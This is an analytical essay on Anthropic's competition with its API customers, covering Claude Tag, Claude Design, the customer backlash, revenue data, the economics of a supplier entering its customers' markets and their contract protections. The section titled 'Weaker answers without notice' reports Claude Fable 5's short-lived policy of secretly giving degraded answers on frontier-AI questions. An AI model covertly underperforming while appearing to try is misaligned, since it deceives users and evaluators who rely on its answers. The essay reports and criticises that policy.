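Salesforce, which sells software that companies use to keep track of their customers, bought the workplace chat service Slack for $27.7 billion in 2021. In March 2026 it added more than 30 AI features to Slackbot, Slack's built-in assistant, all of them running on Claude. Later that year Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which puts Claude into Slack conversations. People type @Claude to give it a task, and it works where everyone can see. It also remembers earlier discussions and can follow up on unanswered questions.

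Slackbot and Claude Tag can do many of the same things for the same people in the same window. The Information reported that some Salesforce employees were confused to see their employer promoting Claude Tag on social media. The Next Web's *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor* adds that they also worried about Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building business agents. The trade publication Salesforce Ben asked what Claude Tag meant for Agentforce and pointed out that Claude is Anthropic's product, even if Salesforce needs its popularity. The employees benefit if Agentforce does well, but they also know more than most outsiders about Salesforce's plans for it.

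Agentforce had reached $800 million in annual recurring revenue, up 169% in a year, before Claude Tag could have had any effect. If customers come to prefer Claude Tag, the first sign in later results would be weaker demand for Slackbot's paid features.

Salesforce has more reason than Figma to put up with this. It expected to spend $300 million on Anthropic's tokens in 2026, but it also owned about 1% of Anthropic, which would be worth nearly $10 billion at the valuation InvestmentNews reported, close to $1 trillion. Salesforce would therefore gain something from Claude Tag's success even if Slackbot did worse. People who use Claude Tag in Slack also still need Slack, but that advantage may not last. Anthropic planned to bring Claude Tag to email and to Microsoft Teams, Slack's main competitor, which would let a company keep Claude Tag and drop Slack.

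Microsoft already competes with Anthropic in more than one market. It buys Claude for GitHub Copilot, which competes with Claude Code. Anthropic has since added Claude Slides, which does some of what PowerPoint does. Microsoft is large enough to withstand this competition, and it has often competed with its own suppliers.

Bratton's *Figma and HubSpot CEOs Say They Aren’t Fazed by Risks* counts 27 software companies that named AI agents as a competitive risk in their 2026 securities filings, up from seven in the same period a year earlier. Lawyers add such warnings partly to protect companies from lawsuits, so the increase is better evidence of worry than of harm. Spending data from Ramp were reassuring. Its customers' spending on AI tokens had risen thirteenfold since January 2025, but their spending on specialised software was also rising. Some of the fastest-growing sellers were AI startups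 with one specific use, such as Granola, which takes notes in meetings. Those figures date from April, before Anthropic released Claude for Legal and its finance agents.

### Less warning, and a price for publicity

The Information's June report also said, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic had changed how it treats the customers it is about to compete with. Anthropic did not immediately respond to PYMNTS's request for comment.

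According to the report, Anthropic used to tell customers when it was about to launch a product that might compete with theirs, and no longer always does. OpenAI has also become less forthcoming. With a few weeks' warning, a small company can bring forward a feature, prepare its salespeople or put off a price rise. Figma heard about Claude Design several weeks ahead, according to the same publication, so it had more warning than some customers now get, although the description turned out to be incomplete.

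There is no evidence that Anthropic had promised anyone such notice. Companies have ordinary reasons to keep a launch quiet, and news of Claude Design got out three days early anyway. But customers had presumably come to rely on the warnings when deciding how much of their business to build on Claude, and Anthropic benefited from that trust.

The other claim is that Anthropic told a coding startup to raise its spending on Claude by 50% if it wanted to stay in the publicity for new models. A startup whose praise is quoted in a launch announcement can reach thousands of possible buyers. Under that condition, a startup spending $10 million a year on Claude would have to spend another $5 million, mostly by giving Claude more work or moving work to it from other suppliers.

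Software companies often give their biggest customers the best treatment, and a sales manager may have seen this as an ordinary volume target. It is still more troubling than a discount, because readers of a launch announcement take the comments as a sign of which companies know the model well, and would trust them less if they knew that some customers had to spend more to be included. The startup would also be paying more to the company that makes Claude Code. However, this is one startup's anonymous account, and it does not show that Anthropic generally sets such terms.

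### OpenAI's customers face the same problem

A customer that leaves Anthropic because of this competition will face much the same problem at OpenAI. Codex competes with the coding companies that buy OpenAI's models, just as Claude Code competes with Anthropic's coding customers. In August, the head of Codex said it had passed 20 million weekly active users, 凤凰网 reported. CNBC obtained internal figures showing about the same number for OpenAI's coding and office agents combined, so Codex alone may have somewhat fewer.

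OpenAI has also been willing to compete with much closer partners. The Information reported that OpenAI was developing an alternative to GitHub, whose owner, Microsoft, is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. If OpenAI had bought Windsurf, it would have owned a direct competitor of Cursor and every other code editor that used OpenAI's models.

There is no public record of a named chief executive at an OpenAI customer questioning OpenAI's candour, as one questioned Anthropic's over Claude Design. OpenAI may have been lucky or more tactful, or Anthropic may simply have had more coding customers who could object. The Information calculated in June that Anthropic and OpenAI together were growing faster than the next 32 large AI startups combined, according to The Decoder. Many of those startups buy models from one or both companies.

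## What did the Wall Street Journal report in July 2026, and did customers leave?

The Wall Street Journal reported in late July 2026 that startup founders, software executives and AI researchers had come to distrust Anthropic. Some founders had turned to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some companies moved work away from Claude that year, but mostly to save money. Public reports give only one clear case of a customer moving because Anthropic had entered its market. Anthropic's revenue kept rising quickly, though more slowly than in the spring.

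### What the founders told the Journal

The Journal's article, which also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* (2026), attributed the distrust first to Anthropic's competitive tactics, with Claude Design as the main example, and then to the guardrails on its models and its lack of support for open-weight models. According to 凤凰网科技, founders and startup executives called the launch a wake-up call. Some concluded that Anthropic might release competing tools and take their customers, and only then looked seriously at cheaper open-weight models, especially ones from outside the leading American labs.

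Sarah Sachs, Notion's head of AI, was in the audience when Dylan Field criticised Anthropic's candour. She told the Journal that the whole industry had learned a lot from the episode, and that some companies "might have been overly trusting". She didn't say which companies she meant, or that Notion had stopped using Claude. A company could respond to her concern by adding a second supplier without spending less with Anthropic.

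The Journal relied on interviews and gave no count of lost contracts. Interviews are a good way to learn what founders fear, but a reporter writing about a backlash will mostly talk to people who are part of it. None of the people 凤凰网科技 named in its summary described moving work away from Claude. Apart from Sachs, Field and Anthropic's chief executive, they were two academics, the head of a small AI startup and a researcher at a protest, and one of the academics defended Anthropic. Short retellings made the shift to cheaper models sound more definite. Drecksler (2026), in *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash*, wrote that founders, executives and researchers had "moved budgets" to those models, whereas the longer summary said they were starting to turn to them.

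The timing also casts doubt on the founders' explanation, because cheap models were gaining customers before Claude Design could have had much effect. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, written in the spring, lists platforms that run cheap open models among the fastest-growing sellers to businesses that use Ramp's cards. The models were also getting better. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, released the large open-weight model Kimi K3 in July, the same month as the Journal's article. Founders who switched that summer may have wanted to save money as well as avoid Figma's experience, and they may have emphasized Figma to reporters because it made a better story.

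### Weaker answers without notice

The distrust grew in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a more safeguarded version of its most powerful model, Mythos. Anthropic disclosed in the 319-page system card, the safety document released with the model, that Fable would deliberately give weaker answers to some questions about building advanced AI models and that users would not be told.

The passage, which Willison (2026) quoted, covered requests about "frontier LLM development", such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a large model across many machines. Anthropic planned to weaken Fable's answers by changing its instructions, adjusting its internal activity as it wrote, or retraining a small part of it. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

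Fable's ordinary safeguards would have passed a question about a dangerous virus to a less powerful model and shown a notice. An engineer who asked why a training run kept stalling would instead have got a plausible but poor answer from Fable itself. They might have lost days following it, or concluded that Fable was bad at this kind of work. Researchers who test models would have had the same trouble, because they could not have told a weak model from a restricted one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes this as one of the critics' main worries.

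Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted a spokesperson who said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and software that called Fable through the API would receive a reason for the refusal. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it had first hidden the limits because people can test a visible safeguard with different wordings until one works, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be aimed more narrowly and blocks fewer harmless requests. This engineering explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why paying customers should have accepted bad answers without knowing it.

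Most founders who build on Claude would never have run into the limit, because they don't train large models. It mattered to them because it showed that Anthropic could lower the quality of Claude's answers for certain uses without their noticing. Anthropic's terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and some large customers, including Figma and Cursor, were working on their own models. Those customers could reasonably wonder which of their questions would trigger the limit. But there is no evidence that Anthropic ever weakened Claude's answers to a customer because that customer competed with one of Anthropic's applications.

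Anthropic told the Journal that it restricted answers to stop foreign adversaries from using its models in ways that create serious security risks. In June it had given a slightly different reason, that recent models could speed up their own development. The two reasons are compatible, because a rival lab abroad could use Claude to build a better model faster. As of July, Anthropic still refused flagged requests, and Willison thought it should drop the restriction altogether.

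### Thirty days of customers' data

Anthropic also didn't offer zero data retention for Fable 5. It kept customers' requests and the model's answers for 30 days, for what it called trust and safety purposes. The rule applied only to Fable and Mythos, its most capable models. A startup that had promised law firms that no supplier would store their documents could therefore keep using Claude Opus but couldn't offer them Fable.

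凤凰网科技 reported that companies that handle sensitive data complained, and that some feared Anthropic would train new models on what they sent and use those models to build competing products. Anthropic replied that its employees could not view the retained conversations and that it had promised not to train on them. If both statements are true, the data could contribute little to a rival product. But the first is surprisingly absolute, because someone investigating misuse would normally need to read the conversation. Customers also had no easy way to check either statement, so how much the replies reassured them depended on how much they already trusted Anthropic.

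Zero data retention would not have removed the fear of competition entirely. Anthropic has to count each customer's tokens to bill them, and those totals are enough to show which kinds of software are selling well. Anthropic still had customers with zero data retention by the autumn, since its guide to Claude Design lists them as an exception. It is unclear whether later versions of Fable still keep data for 30 days.

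Open-weight models gave these customers an alternative. The research firm Sacra notes that American hosting companies such as Fireworks run Kimi K3 on US servers with zero data retention. A company that didn't want its data sent to Chinese servers or stored by Anthropic could therefore use Kimi, if it was good enough for the job.

The third grievance concerned an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. More than 70 companies signed it, including Google and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* recounts that Anthropic did not, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never called for a ban. Critics suspected Anthropic of wanting to hold back cheaper competitors.

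### Which companies switched, and why

Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, comes closest to the founders' account. Sacra cites a *Forbes* report from November that Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. Spellbook chose another large American lab with its own products rather than an open-weight model. It may have thought OpenAI was less likely to sell software to lawyers, or it may have wanted a model as strong as Claude.

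Other well-known companies also reduced their reliance on Claude or planned to, mostly for other reasons. In early July, Wheatley (2026) wrote in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* that Microsoft's motive was cost.

| Company | What it did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spellbook | Moved much of its model spending to OpenAI | Anthropic entered its market |
| Cursor | Built its own model, Composer 2.5, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 | Probably cost and control |
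| Microsoft | Reportedly began replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own | Cost |
| Figma | Gave more of its AI work to its own model | Cost and speed |

Training their own models let Cursor and Figma both cut costs and rely less on a supplier that competes with them, so it is hard to tell how much each reason mattered. But they were under pressure to cut costs regardless of the competition. Figma's margins had fallen before Claude Design existed, and Cursor's customers were refusing to renew at higher prices.

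Many of Anthropic's customers wanted to spend less without leaving. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that used Ramp's data on 70,000 companies. By late August, Fable 5's share of those companies' spending on Anthropic's tools had not risen much above 11%. In the past, businesses had usually moved to the most powerful model available. Analysts and Anthropic's investors put the change down mainly to Fable's high price, and to older models being good enough for most work. The US government had forced Anthropic to take Fable offline for nearly three weeks soon after its release, which probably also slowed adoption.

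Customers could save money without leaving Anthropic. At the autumn prices that Sacra lists, a request with 100,000 tokens of code and a 5,000-token answer cost $1.25 on Fable 5.1, 50 cents on Opus 5.5 and 25 cents on Sonnet 5.5. A company that moved its routine work from Fable to Sonnet would cut that part of its bill by 80%. It would also get zero data retention back, if its contract included it.

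Customers had complained about the cost of Claude well before the Journal's article. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) relays a consultant's story of a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The story is second-hand and nobody has named the client, so it is weak evidence of what customers ordinarily pay. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* gives a more typical reason to switch providers. Anthropic was strict about discounts once customers had used up the tokens they had bought, which gave OpenAI a chance to offer more flexible terms.

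### What the spending data show

Business spending on AI showed little sign of a broad move from Claude to open-weight models in the first half of the year. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, published before the Journal's article, found no visible effect of Chinese models on the number of businesses buying from OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp thought the growth of Chinese models might be overrated, but saw it as a sign of a real weakness for the American labs, because many businesses were looking for cheaper ways to do particular tasks.

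Ramp also reasoned that the labs would have cut prices broadly if they had been losing much business. They hadn't done so then, but that changed over the summer. Anthropic disclosed that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts had reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, suggested that competitors' price cuts might be the cause. If so, customers who stayed with Anthropic were already benefiting from its competitors' cheaper models. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open-weight models can hold down what the labs charge without winning market share.

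AI spending by the top 1% of spenders peaked at about the same time, in July, according to Ramp data from more than 85,000 American businesses cited in SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). The data cover spending on all AI suppliers together. A company that moved a $1 million budget from Anthropic to OpenAI would leave the total unchanged, but one that replaced Claude with a model at a fifth of the price would reduce it by $800,000. So the stall fits better with companies economising, by using cheaper models or less AI, than with companies moving their budgets to another expensive lab.

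The stall was short. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that spending rose again in October, by 1.65%, to a new peak, and that the top 1% also spent more. At 1.65% a month, spending would grow by about 22% in a year, which is still slow for this industry.

Neither Ramp's figures nor token counts can show how much money left Anthropic for open-weight models. Ramp's figures cover card payments and invoices, and they probably miss some use of open-weight models. A company that downloads a model and runs it on rented servers pays a cloud provider, so the payment may look like ordinary computing. Token counts don't measure spending, because a cheap model can process far more tokens than an expensive one and still earn less. OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many models, ranked OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna third by tokens in mid-August and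 Claude Opus 5 ninth, but Sacra notes that OpenRouter itself cautions against reading its rankings as spending.

### Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence against a mass departure of customers. Anthropic filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public and added its third-quarter results a week later. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that revenue was $16.96 billion for July to September, up from $11.56 billion the quarter before and $1.38 billion a year earlier.

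Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Growth rates tend to fall as a company gets bigger, but the dollar increase also shrank, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Adding back the $600 million of price cuts and discounts brings the third-quarter increase to $6.0 billion, so lower prices explain part of the slowdown. Customers using less, or adding work more slowly, would explain more of it. OpenAI's Codex was also growing faster than Claude Code in August.

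When customers leave, Anthropic's revenue falls much sooner than Figma's. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from businesses that paid for what they used, and many could cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A customer that stopped using Claude in August would have stopped paying that month, while a Figma customer might have had months left on its subscription. If a large part of Anthropic's business had gone elsewhere after the Journal's article, third-quarter revenue would probably have shown it. Sacra estimates that revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October, up from $65 billion in July, so there was no sudden drop in October either.

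### How revenue and distrust can grow together

The startups in the Journal's article could all have been telling the truth, and the effect on these figures could still be too small to see. If 500 startups each paid Anthropic $1 million a year and each moved half its work to an open-weight model, Anthropic would lose $250 million a year. That is about $62 million a quarter, or less than 0.4% of its third-quarter revenue. For comparison, Rijo reports that more than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million in the previous year, and about 250 of those had brought in over $10 million.

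Customers who stayed were also spending far more, which would have hidden many departures. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that a typical group of existing customers was paying roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, even counting those who had left. If ten customers each spent $1 million last year, three could leave and retention would still be about 900% if the other seven each spent almost $13 million this year, for a total of about $90 million.

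New kinds of buyers may matter as well. Businesses have been moving some of their ordinary software budgets to AI companies. The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software* cites purchasing data from the software firm Zip in which AI providers received 8% of spending. A bank or a manufacturer that buys Claude for its staff has no product for Anthropic to copy. It may even welcome the new Anthropic products that alarm software founders, because it gets another tool from a supplier it already pays.

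A customer that distrusts Anthropic also doesn't have to leave at once. A software company that thinks Anthropic may become its competitor still has to offer its users a good product now, and Claude may be the best model available for some work. Axios noted in the summer that businesses kept paying Anthropic's premium prices despite the complaints. It makes sense for such a company to keep using Claude where it is clearly better, while making its software work with other models and giving easy tasks to cheaper ones. Its payments to Anthropic could keep rising while it does this.

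The flexible contracts make staying easier because a customer that can leave next month loses little by waiting. Anthropic has tried to get longer commitments by offering lower token prices to businesses that agree to minimum spending over several years, and some have accepted. Revenue that customers had committed to by contract but Anthropic had not yet earned rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September, the same months when the Journal found founders turning away. But $13.8 billion is less than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone. Most of its customers have committed to very little and could switch quickly if another model became as good and cheaper.

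## Why would a model supplier compete with its customers, and what restrains it?

A model supplier can usually earn more from a person who uses its own product than from one who uses the same model through a customer's product. It also learns more from that person, and new products are cheap to build because the model does most of the work. The main restraint is the risk that other customers will switch to another supplier. Anthropic's contracts and competition law give customers little protection, so the strength of this restraint depends on how easily they can switch.

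### What a direct user is worth

When a designer uses Claude through Figma Make, Figma collects the subscription and Anthropic earns only the price of the tokens. Anthropic collects the full subscription if the designer subscribes to Claude instead. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people on Claude's Enterprise plan who don't write code bring in a little under $75 a month on average. Figma's direct costs in the second quarter, which also covered hosting and support, were about $20 million a month, or roughly $1.50 for each of its 13 million monthly users. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because many people use Figma without using its AI features. But even someone who uses Make heavily would probably bring Anthropic more money as a Claude subscriber.

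Direct users are also slower to leave. A software company can switch to another lab's model soon after a better one comes out, while a person whose drafts and design system are in Claude Design has more to move. This matters because Anthropic's lead in models can disappear quickly. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the third quarter's slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to competitors'. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* argues that Anthropic needs to expand into more of its customers' workflows and make itself hard to replace. If models become cheap and interchangeable, as in ION Analytics' worst case, a company that sells only models will have little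 left to charge for.

Anthropic can also learn more from its own products. Suppose someone asks for a sign-up page and corrects it five times before accepting it. Those corrections show what that user considers a good page, which is useful for training a model. If the request came through Figma Make, Anthropic's standard business terms would forbid training on them. But Anthropic can train on consumer chats unless the user turns the setting off, according to Terms.Law, a site that compares suppliers' terms. If Claude Design follows the same rule, Anthropic can train on data from its users on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Data from Team and Enterprise customers has the same protection as Figma's.

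Finally, some products are close to what the model already does well. An app's interface is code, and Claude was good at writing code before Anthropic had a design tool. Valiukas found that the first Claude Design was largely the ordinary model with long instructions and a set of tools. Anthropic could therefore build it with a small team and drop it without losing much money if it failed. A payroll service would be much less attractive to copy, because most of the work is in handling tax rules, connecting to banks and taking responsibility for mistakes.

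### When entry stops paying

A supplier profits from entering a customer's market if it makes more from the users it wins than the API profit it loses on those users plus the profit it loses when other customers leave. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A hypothetical supplier sells model access to a design company. For an average user, the design company pays $10 a month for tokens that cost the supplier $5 to produce, so the supplier makes $5 of API profit per user. The supplier then launches its own design tool at $20 a month. After spending $5 on running the model and $5 on support and sales, it makes $10 per user. The tool attracts 100,000 people, of whom 40,000 leave the design company's product and 60,000 had never used it.

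The supplier gains $1 million a month from the new tool and loses $200,000 in API profit on the 40,000 who switched. It also makes $10 million a month in API profit from its other customers, some of whom may leave because they fear it will enter their market next.

| Share of other API profit lost | Gain from the new tool | API profit lost on users who switched | Profit lost from other customers | Net result per month |
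|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $0 | +$800,000 |
| 2% | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | +$600,000 |
| 8% | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 | $0 |
| 15% | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $1,500,000 | −$700,000 |

Entry becomes unprofitable once the supplier loses 8% of its other API profit. If that business were four times as large, the break-even point would be 2%, so a supplier with many customers and one small new product has the most to lose by alarming them. Including the cost of building the tool, which the example omits, would lower the break-even point further.

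Losing Figma as a customer would hardly matter to Anthropic. If all of Figma's direct costs in the second quarter had gone to Anthropic, they would have made up about half a percent of Anthropic's revenue. The much larger risk is that hundreds of other companies draw a lesson from what happened to Figma.

The supplier also has to consider what it would lose by staying out. Google already offers a free design tool. If half of the 40,000 people who switched would soon have left for Google's tool anyway, the supplier would have lost half of that $200,000 in API profit without launching anything. Customers are also less likely to leave the supplier if other labs are entering their markets. Each lab's decision to compete with its customers therefore makes the same decision easier for the others.

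### Running the model at cost

In the example, the supplier and its customer both charge $20 for a similar product, but the supplier has a clear cost advantage because the customer buys tokens at the list price.

| Per user, per month | Customer's product | Supplier's product |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $20 | $20 |
| Model use | $10 | $5 |
| Support and sales | $5 | $5 |
| Profit | $5 | $10 |

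If the supplier cuts its price to $14, it still makes $4 per user. The customer would lose $1 per user at that price, so it couldn't match the cut for long.

The advantage is smaller than it looks, though, because the supplier loses $5 of API profit on each user it takes from the customer. At $14, it makes only $4 on that user, so it would be better off not taking them unless it expected to raise the price later or gain something else, such as training data. The low price makes much more sense for the 60,000 people who had never used the customer's product, since the supplier earned nothing from them before.

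A shortage of computing capacity also reduces the advantage. If all the supplier's chips are busy, its own tool uses tokens it could have sold to someone else for $10. Anthropic was short of capacity in 2025, so serving its own users meant turning away business. Big customers also get discounts from the list price and can give easy tasks to cheaper models.

A supplier can sell its own subscriptions for less than the tokens in them cost to produce. Forrester judged in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that suppliers were still partly subsidising AI use, and it expected investors to end this. While the subsidy lasts, a customer that pays for every token struggles to match the supplier's price. By October 2026 Anthropic's revenue exceeded its spending on computing, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*, so it was at least not selling below the cost of computing across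 its whole business.

### What happened on Amazon and Android

Economists have studied similar decisions by companies that run online marketplaces and app stores. Zhu and Liu, in *Competing with Complementors* (2018), tracked about 164,000 products that only independent sellers offered on Amazon. Ten months later, Amazon had started selling about 3% of them itself. It was more likely to choose popular, well-rated products and less likely to choose those that took sellers a lot of effort to grow. Its entry lowered shipping costs and raised demand for the products, but the sellers it now competed with became less inclined to expand on Amazon.

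The study was observational, so Amazon may have picked products that were about to sell well anyway. Economists who later used data that Amazon supplied found little sign of systematic harm to sellers. In their results, Amazon seemed to choose products more to make the marketplace attractive to shoppers than to take over its sellers' business.

*Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) compared Android apps in markets that Google seemed likely to enter with apps in other markets. Developers who faced the threat updated the exposed apps less and raised the prices of those apps. They also moved their effort to new apps and to ones Google didn't threaten. These changes began before Google had released a competing app, so a supplier can affect what its customers build by making them expect it to compete.

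Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2018), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, found the opposite effect on innovation when Google released Google Photos in 2015. They followed 6,620 apps, comparing photography apps with similar apps that Google Photos did not affect. After the release, photography apps became 9.6% more likely to receive a major update. The most likely explanation in their analysis was that Google Photos drew attention to photography apps in general, which gave their makers more reason to invest. Bigger and more diversified developers benefited most. A major update isn't always a major improvement, but the result shows that a platform owner's entry doesn't always stop other companies from investing.

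A third retailer, JD.com in China, seems to have been cautious. According to UCLA Anderson Review, researchers examined nearly 2,300 groups of similar products for one month. JD.com was already competing with its sellers in 61 and entered another 18 during the month. The researchers assume in their model that the company stays out of a market if entering would drive sellers away, because it would lose their commissions and fees, as in the design example. The sample was too small to show how JD.com's entry affected prices or sales.

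Like Amazon, Anthropic sells to companies it competes with, and it can see from their bills which ones are growing. It also first entered coding, the field of its biggest known customer. Its record in design and law fits Zhu and Liu's finding about effort. It entered design, where the model could do a lot immediately, but has only partly matched the specialists in law, who spent years adapting to how law firms work.

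The differences mostly favour Anthropic's customers. A seller who leaves Amazon loses Amazon's shoppers, and a developer who leaves Android loses everyone with an Android phone. Figma has its own users and could replace Claude in Make without most of them having to do anything. But Figma shouldn't expect the benefit that photography apps got from Google Photos. Newly interested users could find those apps in the same store as Google's, whereas someone who discovers AI design in Claude may never see Figma.

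A model supplier is also harder to plan around than Amazon, because it can enter a market just by improving its model, whereas Amazon had to decide to sell a product. People were already asking Claude for web pages before Anthropic had a design team working on it, and a better Claude would have taken some prototyping work from Figma even without Claude Design.

### Would Anthropic keep its best models for itself?

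Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who sits on Cursor's board, has raised the fear that the labs will keep their best models for their own products. Cursor could survive paying more for Claude than Claude Code does, but it would be in much worse trouble if Claude Code had a clearly better model that nobody else could buy. Casado has an interest in Cursor's success, but a lab could easily do what he describes.

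Anthropic has withheld Claude 4 from Windsurf, and it first planned to weaken some of Fable's answers without telling users. Its *Service Specific Terms* also allow it to designate some models as "Covered Models" and attach extra conditions to them.

Anthropic may have the most reason to hold back a model for research. Mowshowitz reads its share prospectus as describing a plan to have AI do more and more of the work of improving AI, and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believed this might well prefer to use its strongest model to build the next one and let customers wait. That would hurt Cursor even if Anthropic had no coding product.

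So far, Anthropic has mostly put its new models on sale quickly. Claude Design ran on Opus 4.7, which customers could buy the day before Claude Design launched. Rijo reports that Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that the building blocks it offers customers "are the same ones we use to build our own applications". A false statement in a prospectus could lead to lawsuits, but this one covers tools, not timing or price.

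Withholding its best models would also be expensive for Anthropic. New models bring in most of its revenue, and it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's count. If Claude Code alone had the newest Claude, everyone else would have a strong reason to buy from OpenAI or Google. Anthropic could do this safely only with a long lead over both, and it didn't have one in 2026.

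A head start of a few weeks or months is more likely, and customers would have trouble detecting it. The Claude Design team must have been working with Opus 4.7 before most customers could buy it. *Model access for third parties*, a forum post about AI safety researchers' access to models, predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. The post says that outsiders were still fairly close to parity when it was written, but that they could lose it soon. Even three months would matter to an app company if the new model made a new kind of product possible.

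### Anthropic's terms and its prospectus

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service". In the version recorded in May 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, this includes training competing models and reselling Claude, "except as expressly approved by Anthropic". An earlier version of the clause didn't mention resale.

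OpenAI and Google have similar rules about competing models, but Anthropic's rule covers competing products and services of any kind, so it applies to more customers whenever Anthropic launches something new. When Figma released Make in 2025, Anthropic had no design tool for it to compete with. A year later it had one, and someone reading the rule strictly could say that Figma was using Claude to improve a competing product.

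Anthropic doesn't seem to apply the clause that strictly. It still sells Claude to Cursor and GitHub, whose coding tools compete with Claude Code. It may have approved this in separate contracts, which large customers often negotiate. A small startup on the standard terms has no such approval and would have to rely on Anthropic's restraint. Enforcing the clause against a well-known customer would frighten other customers, so the startup is probably safe in practice, but its investors might still want written approval.

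The clause restricts only the customer. The published language does not require Anthropic to stay out of a customer's market or to warn the customer before entering it.

The terms protect data better. Customers keep the rights to what they send and own what Claude produces. The text ConductAtlas recorded also states that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." A customer can waive this protection by joining the Development Partner Program, which lets Anthropic use the customer's data in products and for training. Terms.Law rated Anthropic's default the most protective of the three suppliers it compared. However, Anthropic can still learn from its customers' bills, because the ban covers only training.

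Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, makes clear that the company plans to sell applications as well as models. Rijo quotes its description of Claude as "models, platform, and applications". One application, Claude Cowork, is an agent for office work that reads files and operates other programs. Anthropic reports that people adopted Cowork faster than Claude Code at the same stage. Customers whose products help office workers with such tasks can probably expect more competition.

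Anthropic also buys from its competitors. Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), points out that much of its computing power depends on customers who are also competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, offer Claude to their own cloud customers, and have their own AI products. Anthropic's position with them is in some ways like Figma's with Anthropic, but Anthropic is a far larger buyer and has several of these suppliers to choose from.

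The prospectus also describes a legal duty that might cover customers, though they could not enforce it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Customers could argue that they are among those people, but Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over that balance.

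### Switching, and the threat of switching

The most practical protection is multi-homing, which means buying from several suppliers so that a company can replace any one of them. The company puts its own software between its product and the models, tests each new model on its own set of tasks, and sends each kind of request to the cheapest model that does it well enough. If Anthropic raises its prices or launches a competing product, the company can move some of its requests to other suppliers within days.

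Using more than one model supplier is still a lot of trouble. Instructions that work well on Claude may give worse results on another model, so someone has to keep testing them on each one. A company that spreads its spending may also lose volume discounts. The new supplier may become a competitor too. Spellbook, for example, has no guarantee that OpenAI will stay out of legal software.

Open-weight models give stronger protection because, once a company has downloaded one, its maker can't take it back, raise the price of running it, or read the requests. But a company that uses an open-weight model to compete with Claude Code may be offering its users a weaker product, so these models work best for routine tasks.

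Some large customers, including Figma and Cursor, have trained their own models. Most startups can't afford to, and a customer's own model usually handles only part of the work. Still, using it for common requests reduces what the customer pays its supplier and makes a threat to leave more believable.

Customers could also try to negotiate a contract that protects them. It might require Anthropic to give 90 days' notice before launching a competing product, to sell the customer new models on the day its own products get them, or to keep staff who see the customer's plans away from product teams. A promise of notice would have helped Figma more than any goodwill. But a supplier has little reason to accept such terms except from its biggest customers, and even then notice is awkward because it reveals an unreleased product to a competitor. No such promise from Anthropic is publicly known.

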